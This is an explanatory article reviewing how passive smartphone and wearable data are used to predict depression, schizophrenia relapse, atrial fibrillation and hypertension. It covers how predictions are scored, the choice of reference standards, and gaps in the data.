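# How reliable are health predictions from passive smartphone and wearable data?

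## What passive sensing predicts and how predictions are scored

Passive sensing collects data from a phone or wearable without the user having to do anything. A phone records movement, location and screen use, and a smartwatch also records pulse. Researchers and companies train statistical models on these records to estimate whether the user has a health condition or will soon develop one. The conditions include depression, anxiety, relapse in schizophrenia, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes unnoticed. Psychiatric researchers call the field digital phenotyping. They often combine passive data with active data, which the user has to supply, such as answers to a daily question about mood.

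Clinicians see patients briefly every few weeks or months, and questionnaires rely on memory, while a phone keeps recording between visits. How well the recordings reflect a patient's health depends on a series of processing steps, each of which can introduce error.

### From raw signal to score

An accelerometer measures acceleration many times a second, GPS gives location, and the operating system logs each time the screen turns on or off. Most smartwatches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Psychiatric studies use the phone's sensors more than the pulse. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (Alam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of people with diagnosed disorders. Of these, 28 used location, 26 movement, 24 call and message logs, 24 some measure of sleep, and only eight physiological signals.

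Raw signals need cleaning. A heart beats roughly 30 to 240 times a minute, or 0.5 to 4 times a second, so software can filter a PPG signal to discard slower changes as drift and much faster ones as noise. GPS fixes scatter even when a phone lies still, so software groups nearby fixes into places. Masud and colleagues, whose study is one of 42 covered in *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), used a radius of 40 metres and a minimum of five points. Choices like these differ between studies and often go unreported. In Alam and colleagues' review, 17 of the 47 studies described no preprocessing.

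From the cleaned signal, software computes features. A feature is a number, such as hours at home per day, that a model takes as input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *StudentLife*, followed 48 students at Dartmouth College through a ten-week term and set out how they built theirs. Their app classed the student's activity every two seconds as stationary, walking, running, cycling or driving. For each ten-minute period, which holds 300 of these labels, it worked out the share that were not stationary, and it counted the period as active if that share passed a threshold. The sum of the active periods was the day's activity duration. A full day of 43,200 labels thus became one number. (By this rule an hour in a car seems to count as an active hour.)

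Some features are themselves predictions. No phone sensor measures sleep, so the app estimated a night's sleep as a weighted sum of four quantities, drawn from light, phone use, stillness and sound:

$$\text{sleep duration} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i F_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Here each $F_i$ is one of the four quantities and each $\alpha_i$ is a weight learned from training data. The estimate was accurate to within about 32 minutes. Any depression model that uses this estimate as its measure of sleep has the same error in its input.

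The model also needs a label, the answer it should learn to give. In depression research, the label often comes from the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), a self-report scale with versions of different lengths. The PHQ-9 has nine items scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. The label is also the reference standard, the measurement that investigators accept as the truth and score the prediction against.

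Training fits a model that predicts labels from features. Suppose 200 people each wear a watch for four weeks and then fill in the PHQ-9. Each person's data become a row of features with a PHQ-9 label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new person's features, the trained model returns a score, usually a probability. A threshold then determines whether that person is flagged.

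### Detection, forecasting and change

The word "predict" covers three different tasks in this literature, and a good result in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A detection model estimates whether a person has a condition now, using sensor data from the same period that the label covers. It substitutes for a questionnaire, an interview or an electrocardiogram (ECG). Medical statisticians call this a diagnostic model.

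Forecasting, or prognosis, means predicting a condition that has not yet appeared. In a 2021 study that Shen and colleagues include, Jacobson, Lekkas and colleagues used wearable data to forecast whether anxiety symptoms would get worse over the following 17 to 18 years. A fair test of forecasting needs sensor data that end before the outcome begins, and it must account for people who are already ill. Because depression tends to persist, a model meant to forecast next month's depression can score well by detecting this month's, unless the investigators exclude people who already have it.

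The remaining task is to detect a change in one person by comparing their data with their own earlier days, rather than with an average patient. Adler and colleagues, whose work appears in both reviews, trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct data from days when people with schizophrenia were relatively well. They counted a day as an anomaly if the networks reconstructed it badly, then checked whether anomalies became more frequent before a psychotic relapse. However, an anomaly is only a departure from habit, so a holiday, an exam week or a new job could also produce one.

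A model could succeed at one task and fail at another. People with depression might, on average, spend more time at home all year round than people without it. A model could use that difference to tell the two groups apart but still miss the week when a particular patient gets worse. Abstracts rarely make clear which task a model performed. For example, *Tracking Depression Dynamics in College Students Using Mobile Phone and Wearable Sensing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that its features "can predict whether or not a student is depressed" from week to week, which describes detection.

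### The measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX does not use phone data, but the same calculations apply to predictions from phones and wearables. The team tested it on 894 women and flagged everyone with an estimated probability of 10% or more.

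| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both are calculated within the table's columns, which group people by whether they actually have the condition, and nobody knows that when the model makes a prediction.

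A patient who already has a result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 296 of 316, or 94%. Both depend heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested, and nearly half of these women had cancer. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision."

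The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of having the condition. For a flag it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity:

$$LR^{+} = \frac{0.954}{1 - 0.643} \approx 2.7$$

Before the test, the odds of malignancy were 434 to 460, or 0.94. For a flagged woman, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises the odds to about 2.5, which matches the 414 to 164 in the top row. For an unflagged woman, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or about 0.07, which lowers the odds to 20 to 296. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

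Accuracy is the share of all people classified correctly, here 710 of 894, or 79%. Engineering papers report it more than any other measure, but it is the easiest to misread. For example, if 5% of a group have a condition, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate.

Unlike the measures so far, the AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, and random guessing gives 0.5. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours make 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. ADNEX gave the malignant tumour the higher probability in about 91% of them, for an AUC of 0.91. Statisticians call this ability to rank people discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUC is high enough to label a model "useful", because the AUC does not account for the consequences of a false alarm or a missed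 case.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would be given a risk of under 1%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability, about 20 in 100 have the condition. ADNEX ranked these women well but was poorly calibrated. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more.

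The journal version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot showing predicted probabilities separately for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs false alarms against true ones. Papers on passive sensing usually omit several of these.

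### StudentLife and the first correlations

Wang and colleagues ran the StudentLife study in the spring of 2013 and released the data publicly. The closest earlier study they could cite that linked continuous sensing with depression had eight residents of a retirement community wear sensors for a week. StudentLife ran longer and enrolled 60 students from a smartphone programming class, 48 of whom finished. Most of the 48 carried a study phone alongside their own.

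Students who slept less had higher PHQ-9 depression scores, with a correlation of −0.36 for the questionnaire taken before the term and −0.38 for the one taken after it. Students around fewer daytime conversations also scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.4. A correlation of −0.38 means that sleep duration accounts for about 14% of the variation in depression scores between students. The team looked for correlations across several features, three parts of the day, four questionnaires and two survey dates, and some correlations appear by chance in a search that large.

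The students filled in the first questionnaire the day before sensing began, so the correlation of −0.36 links a depression score to sleep recorded afterwards. The association is real, but nobody could have used the sleep data to forecast that score. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether a model could predict depression in students whose data had not been used to train it.

The 2018 study from the same university moved from correlation to classification, using weekly answers to a four-item PHQ as the label. Its models identified depressed weeks with a recall of 81.5% and a precision of 69.1%, so about three in ten flags were wrong. The participants were again students.

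### The psychiatric evidence by 2025

Shen and colleagues searched seven databases for studies published between January 2015 and February 2025 that applied machine learning to passive data to monitor clinically diagnosed mental disorders. They aimed to exclude studies of passing stress or mood and studies that used only simulated or laboratory tasks. More than half of the 42 remaining studies concerned depression.

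The median sample was only 60.5 people; 32 studies had fewer than 100 people, and ten had fewer than 50. Samples this small leave wide margins of error even in a well-run study. For example, if a model flags 24 of the 30 people with depression in a study of 60, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. The model might therefore miss anywhere from one in ten cases to more than one in three.

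The studies were also short. Nineteen of the 42 collected passive data for no more than a week, and only two ran for longer than six months. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, and Shen and colleagues note that a manic episode often lasts several weeks. "Monitoring" suggests tracking how one person changes, which a week of data can hardly show, though it can show how two groups of people differ.

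Only one study, by Spulber and colleagues, included external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from people, places or times not used to build it. Most of the other studies used cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside part of their own data for testing. Done properly, cross-validation gives a sound estimate of how well a model performs for the same kind of people under the same conditions, but not of how well it would perform at another hospital or on another brand of watch.

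Reported results therefore vary widely. Shen and colleagues list accuracies from 64% to nearly 99% for random forests, a common type of model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Because the algorithm is the same, most of the difference presumably comes from the data, the task and the testing method. AUCs in the review range from 0.55 to 0.93. Some of the lowest come from Price and colleagues, who tried to detect major depression from movement data in a nationally representative sample. One of their models had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 26%, so it flagged 84% of the people with depression and 74% of the people without it. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which means it gave almost no information about whether someone was depressed. The model they judged best had an AUC of 0.68.

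### What the 92.16% measured

In their conclusions, Shen and colleagues single out an accuracy of 92.16% in "anxiety detection" as a sign of the technology's promise. Their tables include higher accuracies, such as 98.65% and 99.95%, but readers of the abstract will remember 92.16%. The figure comes from *ADAM-sense*, in which Anjum (2021), with Nida Saddaf Khan and Sayeed Ghani, trained models on the motion sensors of a smartphone and a separate motion-sensing unit. In places, the review wrongly credits it to an ECG study by Baygin and colleagues.

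Those models recognised behaviours. According to SFU (2021), the Canadian university where Anjum was a visiting professor, participants wore the sensors while performing activities in a set order, including sitting idle, biting their nails, cracking their knuckles and tapping their hands. The 92.16% is the share of short stretches of movement that the best model assigned to the right activity, not the share of people it correctly classed as having or not having an anxiety disorder. Khan (2021) cautions in *ADAM-Sense*, the description published with the data, that someone who does these things is not necessarily anxious. The review's own rule excluded simulated tasks, so it is also unclear why it included a study in which the nail-biting was scripted.

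The number may overstate even how well the model recognises activities. The model worked on 12-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by 90%. A new window therefore started every 1.2 seconds, and one minute of nail-biting yielded 41 windows instead of the five it would have yielded without overlap. If neighbouring windows are split between the training and test data, the model is tested on recordings nearly identical to those it was trained on. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model in development receives information it would not have in real use, which inflates its test score. The same team's other models scored much lower, including the two halves of the winning hybrid, which scored 79% and 67% on their own. The best of several results on one data set tends to overstate performance, since it is partly due to luck. Shen and colleagues also list no sensitivity, specificity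 or AUC for the model, so a reader cannot tell which behaviours it confused.

### Three questions for any model

One successful external validation in 42 studies would be weak evidence that the predictions work on new people, even if every other result were flawless. Researchers have begun to study this. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) combined wearable recordings from 111 people in three anxiety-provoking activities with two public data sets to test models across activities and populations, and described the question as underexplored.

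Accuracy measured on nearly complete data may not hold for real users, whose data has gaps. The StudentLife researchers emailed students whose phones stopped uploading, gave prizes to those who supplied the most data, and deleted the data from days when a student left the phone in the dormitory. A commercial product has to either give a score for such days or decline to, and a user whose phone stays at home all day may be too unwell to go out. Only six of the 42 studies in Shen and colleagues' review reported how much of their data was missing.

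*Does acting on the prediction help?* A model can do well on new people and incomplete data and still leave patients worse off. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still cause harm through self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model gives a patient little chance of benefiting from a treatment, so the doctor withholds it and the patient does badly. The outcome matches the prediction, so the model scores well, even though the treatment might have worked. The harm would not show up in the two-by-two table. Finding it requires comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors use the model with those of patients whose doctors do not.

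## Choosing the outcome and the reference standard

If a model trained on scores from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, predicts those scores accurately, phone data can stand in for the questionnaire. That doesn't mean phone data can show who a psychiatrist would diagnose with depression, who will be hospitalised or who would benefit from treatment. Each of those claims needs a different label, which investigators have to choose before they collect data because better modelling can't make up for the wrong label.

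### The usual labels

| Label | What it measures | How often investigators can take it | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Self-reported depressive symptoms over two weeks | Every two weeks without overlap | Memory, mood on the day, reluctance to disclose |
| Brief daily self-rating | Mood or a symptom today | Once a day or more | Only one or two questions; skipped answers on bad days |
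| Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) | A clinician's rating of psychotic symptoms after an interview | Often monthly or less | Differences between raters; what the patient remembers and reveals |
| Hospital admission | Whether a crisis led to a hospital stay | Continuously, from records | Few events; depends on beds, family and local practice |
| ECG-confirmed AF | Heart rhythm during the recording | From seconds in a clinic to years with an implant | Episodes outside the recording |
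| Home cuff readings | Blood pressure at rest at home | Several times a day for weeks | Posture, cuff fit, unrecorded high readings |
| 24-hour ambulatory blood pressure | Blood pressure through one day and night | Occasionally | An untypical day, movement, sleep disturbed by the cuff |

A daily mood rating can track a bad week as it happens, but it rests on one or two answers. A PANSS interview covers far more but needs a trained clinician, so a study may have one interview to compare with thirty days of sensor data. Hospital admission is easy to verify, but it depends partly on the health service. Two people may have the same relapse, and one may go into hospital while the other stays at home with relatives who can look after them. Admissions are also rare. If one patient in ten is admitted during a study of 60, the model has six events to learn from.

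AF has the firmest reference standard of these conditions because an ECG shows the heart's rhythm directly, and experts mostly agree on how to read it. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (2022), three cardiologists read the hospital ECGs with an average kappa of 0.88, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Other doctors do worse, at least with tracings from a watch. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), 196 physicians recognised only 74% of the AF tracings, and a wrong automated label multiplied their odds of misreading one by about 32. Whoever supplies the reference reading should therefore do so before seeing the algorithm's answer.

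The harder problem is that AF comes and goes, so an ECG can't show whether a patient had AF outside the recording. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* (2026) excluded 18 pairs of recordings, 3.75% of the total, because the rhythm changed in the short time between the hospital ECG and the consumer one. *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* (2026) followed 20 patients after a procedure that destroys the heart tissue responsible for AF. A 24-hour portable ECG found AF in two of the 19 patients who wore one, while ECGs that patients took on their watches over 12 months found it in 11 of 20. If the 24-hour recording had been the reference standard, most of those 11 would have counted as false alarms.

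Sensitivity also depends on which episodes count. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two watches in people with a recent stroke. Sensitivity in that trial depended largely on how long an episode lasted and how long patients wore the watch. A figure for "sensitivity to AF" therefore means little without a minimum episode length, and researchers running a screening trial such as EQUAL have to define AF before they can count cases.

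Blood pressure changes constantly. A home cuff takes a few readings while the person is seated, whereas an ambulatory monitor takes them at intervals through work, meals and sleep. The same person can have high blood pressure by one method and normal pressure by the other, so a model's accuracy depends on which method supplied the label. The intended use also matters. According to ICT Health's *Study questions effectiveness of Apple Watch hypertension alerts* (2026), Apple's hypertension alert is meant to prompt an evaluation, not to diagnose.

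### How noise hides a real relationship

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences and not from error. A label with a reliability of 0.6 is 40% noise. Suppose a sensor feature and a label each equal a true value plus random error, and the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true values. The errors then widen the spread of both measurements without making them move together, so the correlation shrinks:

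$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{feature}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{label}}}$$

Say that time at home and depression have a true correlation of 0.5, that the phone measures time at home with a reliability of 0.8, and that the depression label has a reliability of 0.6. The study will find, on average,

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.35$$

The feature now appears to explain 12% of the variation in depression instead of 25%, so a weak result may be due to a poor label as much as to a poor sensor.

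The formula also implies that even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with this label at only $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. If a paper reports a correlation of 0.9 against such a label, readers should suspect leakage, or errors that the feature and the label share. Shared errors violate the formula's main assumption and can inflate a correlation. For example, one bad night might keep someone in bed the next day and also make their answers about the whole fortnight more negative.

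Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a daily mood rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of seven daily ratings would have a reliability of 0.82, assuming the person's underlying mood holds steady all week. A study of change cannot make that assumption, so an investigator who wants to detect a sudden drop on Thursday has to accept a noisier label than the weekly average.

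### Near-identical people with opposite labels

Many studies turn a scale into a yes-or-no label. With the usual PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, a person who scores 9 is labelled "not depressed" and a person who scores 10 is labelled "depressed", though they may differ in only one answer. The person who scores 10 also gets the same label as someone who scores 27.

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose the error in a PHQ-9 total has a standard deviation of two points. Someone whose true score is 9 would then score 10 or more about 40% of the time, and someone whose true score is 10 would score 9 or less about equally often. A model that predicted both true scores exactly would still be marked wrong about these two people that often. Splitting the scale at a cutoff also discards information about everyone else. For a bell-shaped score, a split at the median lowers any correlation by about a fifth,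 so the 0.35 in the example above would fall to 0.28.

Some investigators avoid the problem by comparing people with very high scores to people with very low ones. This raises accuracy, but in real use the model will also have to classify everyone in between. Predicting the score itself is usually better. If a decision needs a threshold, investigators can apply it to the prediction afterwards and report how errors vary with distance from the cut-off.

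A single total can also hide opposite behaviours. The PHQ-9 counts both insomnia and sleeping too much under one question, and two people can each score 10 without sharing any symptoms. Relapse in psychosis is a similarly mixed label. Garyfalli, Kalisperakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Smartwatch-Derived Digital Phenotypes Relate to Psychopathology Dimensions* that one earlier study linked relapse to a sharp fall in time at home, while others linked worse negative symptoms to more time there. A model trained to label both patterns as "relapse" gets contradictory examples.

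### Whether staying at home measures a symptom

Negative symptoms of schizophrenia are losses of normal function, unlike hallucinations and delusions, which psychiatrists call positive symptoms. They include avolition (a reduced ability to start and keep up purposeful activity) and asociality (a reduced interest in other people). Both should be detectable in phone data, for example as fewer places visited and fewer calls.

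But many other things leave the same traces. *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists unemployment, poverty, an unsafe neighbourhood, bad weather, physical illness, medication and plain preference as alternative reasons for low mobility. Someone with few calls may have lost interest in company, have nobody to ring, or send messages that the study doesn't record. A correlation can't show whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture.

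Comparing a patient with their own earlier weeks helps with some of this. A person's income and street usually stay the same from week to week, so they can't explain a sudden change, though a cold spell, an infection or a new dose can. Shu and colleagues recommend pairing sensor data with short questions during the day, which can establish whether a social contact was wanted or took effort. They also recommend clinical ratings designed for negative symptoms, and records of medication and side effects. Sedation, for instance, can look like avolition in accelerometer data.

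Location may affect the symptoms themselves. Shu and colleagues cite work by James and colleagues in which people with schizophrenia had more negative symptoms when they were in areas where the residents' ethnic make-up differed from their own. If so, adjusting for location could remove part of what the investigators want to measure.

Clinical ratings are also an imperfect reference standard. To rate avolition, a clinician has to ask what the patient has been doing lately, so the rating may correlate with GPS data partly because both record the same behaviour. Shu and colleagues find consistent but modest associations between mobility and negative symptoms, and argue that no single sensor stream can serve as an outcome in a clinical trial.

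### Heart rate, movement and the PANSS

Garyfalli and colleagues tried to avoid the mixed label of relapse by relating watch data to separate groups of symptoms. Their 38 patients in Athens had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. They wore a Samsung watch for up to 26 months and saw a clinician each month for a PANSS interview. The team split the PANSS into five scores: positive, negative, cognitive/disorganisation, depression/anxiety and excitement/hostility. It then compared each score with that month's average and variability in heart and movement features, using 740 patient-months of data. (The paper also gives a mean follow-up of 11.8 months, which for 38 patients would come to about 450 patient-months, so the two figures don't fit together.)

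Higher positive symptom scores were associated with less variation between successive heartbeats during sleep. Higher negative symptom scores were associated with less movement while awake, and higher scores for depression/anxiety and for excitement/hostility were associated with more movement during sleep. These patterns make clinical sense and support the idea that different symptoms are reflected differently in sensor data.

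They are also small, with each feature accounting for about 1% to 4% of the variation in a symptom score. The largest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which would rise to only about 0.3 after correcting for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Noise in the PANSS is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they are small.

The number of tests weakens the evidence further. The team ran 100 tests, relating 20 features to five scores, and did not correct for multiple testing because the study was exploratory. Even if none of the features were related to symptoms, about five tests would still give a P value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fifteen associations passed the team's checks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them all, but many involve overlapping measures of movement. A strict correction would require a P value below 0.0005, and hardly any of the associations would meet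 that threshold.

Medication complicates the movement findings. When the team added antipsychotic dose to the model, variability in daytime movement no longer had a significant effect of its own on negative scores. Instead, the link between less varied movement and worse symptoms grew stronger at higher doses. Sedation could produce that pattern, since a sedated patient moves less and may seem unmotivated in an interview. Severely ill patients might also get higher doses, and the study can't separate these two explanations. The team compared each interview with watch data from the same month, so the study didn't test forecasting either.

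### What happens to inconclusive readings

Even with a sound reference standard, results can be misleading if investigators drop the cases that the device could not classify. The Apple Watch ECG is an example, though it isn't passive sensing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* (Shahid, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the wearer opens an app and holds a finger to the watch's crown for 30 seconds. The software then labels the recording as AF, normal rhythm or inconclusive.

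Shahid and colleagues pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95%. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, found 94% and 97% for the Apple Watch. They defined a missed case as a patient with AF whose watch reported a normal rhythm, a definition that doesn't cover patients whose watch gave an inconclusive reading. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, found a sensitivity of only 84% for the watch's algorithm, with a specificity of 95%. The meta-analyses included different studies, but how they handled inconclusive readings could explain part of the gap.

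In Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues' *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (2022), the Apple Watch labelled 87 of 100 patients in AF correctly, called seven normal and left six unclassified. Of 100 patients in normal rhythm, it labelled 86 correctly, called one AF and left 13 unclassified. Excluding the unclassified patients gives a sensitivity of 87 of 94, or 93%, and a specificity of 86 of 87, or 99%. (The paper prints these two percentages the other way round.) Counting unclassified readings as wrong lowers sensitivity to 87% and specificity to 86%.

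Other studies found larger drops. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* (2024) reports both sets of figures for a study by Racine and colleagues, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* (2025) does the same for one by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* (2025) scored the same Apple Watch recordings in different ways.

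| Apple Watch study | People | Sensitivity / specificity, favourable count | Sensitivity / specificity, inconclusive counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu-Alrub and colleagues | 200 | 93% / 99% | 87% / 86% |
| Racine and colleagues | 734 | 88% / 98% | 69% / 81% |
| Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues | 74 | 94.6% / 100% (repeats allowed) | 66.2% / 73.4% |
| *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* | 296 | 96.1% / 97.9% | 78.1% / 81.0% |

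Shahid and colleagues entered Pepplinkhuizen's study in their meta-analysis at 93.5% and 100%, close to the favourable count.

Counting every inconclusive reading as an error is too harsh, since a wearer can simply try again. When the investigators in the 296-person study allowed up to three attempts, sensitivity was 92.2% and specificity 91.0%. That is probably the fairest of the three estimates for someone who is willing to repeat the test. (PulseAI Ltd was among the study's funders, and the study also found that an AI reading of the same ECGs left far fewer inconclusive.)

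Inconclusive readings can also carry information. *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (2026) tested another watch, the Masimo W1. Among 165 patients in AF, the watch detected AF in 148, missed it in one and gave an unclassified reading for 16. The reported sensitivity of 99.3% (148 of 149) excludes the unclassified readings; with them included, it is 89.7% (148 of 165). Only one of the 169 people in normal rhythm had an unclassified reading, so such a reading was strong evidence of AF, with a likelihood ratio of about 16.

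Evidence from the Apple Watch is similarly suggestive. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (2026), the watch classified 31.3% of 1,093 recordings as neither AF nor normal. That figure overstates how often the watch fails to reach either result, because patients were more likely to send in abnormal or inconclusive recordings than normal ones. But experts found AF in 57.1% of the recordings the watch had labelled "high heart rate", so a validation that discarded every recording classified as neither AF nor normal would have lost many true cases.

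Investigators can avoid the problem by reporting how all three outputs compare with the reference standard, how many attempts each person had, and what a user should do after the last one fails. This matters even more for passive pulse readings, because movement easily spoils them. In one study that Barrera and colleagues include, 45.4% of an Amazfit watch's PPG recordings were of low quality, compared with 12.8% of its ECGs. A watch can repeat the reading in the background, but if AF itself makes the signal harder to classify, later attempts may fail for the same reason.

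## Handling gaps in the data

A pulse reading spoiled by movement leaves a gap in the record, and nearly every record has gaps. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million day-long wearable records at Google and found that none was complete. The average day lacked 49% of its readings, even after the team had discarded days with more than 80% missing. How researchers handle these gaps affects both whom a model covers and how accurate it seems.

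### Where gaps come from

Some gaps are planned. GPS drains a phone's battery faster than any other sensor, so study apps switch it on in bursts. *Inferring Mobility Measures from GPS Traces with Missing Data* (Barnett and Onnela, 2016) describes a typical schedule of two minutes on and ten minutes off, which leaves 83% of the day unrecorded even with no unplanned gaps.

Data can go missing for many reasons. The phone's operating system may block an app from using a sensor to save power or free the processor, under rules that phone makers mostly keep secret. A user may revoke permission to record location, switch on airplane mode, let the battery run flat or delete the app. A watch records nothing from its wearer while it charges, and a loose strap or a moving wrist can spoil the PPG signal. Sometimes the phone records everything and then fails to upload it. Barnett and Onnela had one volunteer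 run GPS almost continuously for a week, on a schedule that should have missed 12 minutes of data a day, but the phone lost an average of 92 minutes a day.

Data can be missing because the phone's battery died, the app lost a permission it needed, or the participant took the watch off, but these gaps all look the same in the finished data set. If the app also logs battery level, permission settings and whether the watch is on the wrist, researchers can later tell some of these causes apart.

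### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the absence depends on. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) matches each kind with suitable methods:

| Kind | What the absence depends on | Example from sensing | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the person or the value | GPS switched off on a fixed schedule | Almost any, including dropping the gaps |
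| Missing at random | Only things the study recorded | Android phones lose more GPS data than iPhones, and the study knows who has which | Multiple imputation, or extra weight for people who resemble those with gaps |
| Missing not at random | The value that would have been recorded | Someone stays in bed and lets the phone run flat | Explicit assumptions about the missing values, varied to see whether the result changes |

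"Missing at random" means that the recorded data can account for the pattern in the gaps. The name is confusing because "random" usually means there is no pattern.

Gaps caused by the illness itself are the most dangerous for depression models. A person who grows depressed may stop charging the phone, stop wearing the watch or drop out of the study, so data go missing in the weeks that the model needs to recognise. The person then looks well in the data that remain. Researchers can't rule this out from the recorded data alone, because the values they would need to check are missing.

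### Who has more missing data

*Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping* (Kiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how many scheduled phone sensor readings were missing in six studies with 211 participants. At the start of a study, about 19% of accelerometer readings and 27% of GPS readings were missing. The missing share of GPS readings grew by 0.9% of its value each week, so 27% would become about 34% after half a year.

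iPhones had about a third less missing GPS data than Android phones. Black participants had 64% more missing accelerometer data than white participants, but the uncertainty interval ran from 6% to 152%, and 12 of the Black participants came from a single study of nurses, whose work may affect how they use their phones. The team found no clear differences by age, sex or education. Four of the six studies enrolled Harvard undergraduates, though, so the sample could hardly have revealed an effect of age or schooling.

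Individuals differed far more than these groups did. The team estimated that someone one standard deviation above the typical participant had about 2.4 times as much missing GPS data. Charging habits and old batteries may explain part of the difference, but the team had no data on either. It also didn't test whether people lost more data when their symptoms were worse, which developers of a depression model most need to know.

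Later evidence is limited and partly inconsistent. *Digital Phenotyping for Mood Disorders* (2023) found that data quality improved with participants' age but did not differ significantly by gender or race. In a heart-failure app study, *Early psychosocial-behavioral phenotypes associated with subsequent engagement and longitudinal outcomes* (2026), missing outcomes were most common in the group investigators called "Challenged". They had defined the groups partly by how often people synced their devices in the first four weeks, so the finding may partly mean that people who supply little data early also supply little later.

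Tables of missing data leave out people who never enrolled, such as Android users who don't join a study that requires an iPhone. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (2026) limited participation to people who had an iPhone or would borrow one, and only about 2% of its participants used a loan phone.

### Leaving out people with too little data

The simplest way to handle gaps is to require a minimum amount of data and drop everyone who falls short. In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (2025), Terhorst, Messner and colleagues used the INSIGHTS app to collect data from Android users in Germany. The PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire, was completed by 201 participants. The team excluded 94 of them for missing more than half of their data, counting both sensor features and the short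 mood ratings the app requested each day, which left 107 people.

For each person, the team also kept only the 14-day period with the least missing data. The 94 therefore had too little data even in their most complete fortnight. If people record less when they are unwell, this rule also tends to select the fortnights in which they felt better.

The excluded people did not differ significantly from the others in age, gender or depression. Terhorst and colleagues took this as support for the view that technical faults had not occurred systematically. This offers some reassurance, but the comparison was weak. With groups of 107 and 94 people, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, which the team cites as clinically relevant.

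Among the people who remained, phone features explained about 20% of the variation in depression scores (confidence interval 8% to 36%). Under the same coverage rule, a clinic that offered the app to everyone could expect no usable prediction for roughly half of its patients.

### Filling a gap with one value

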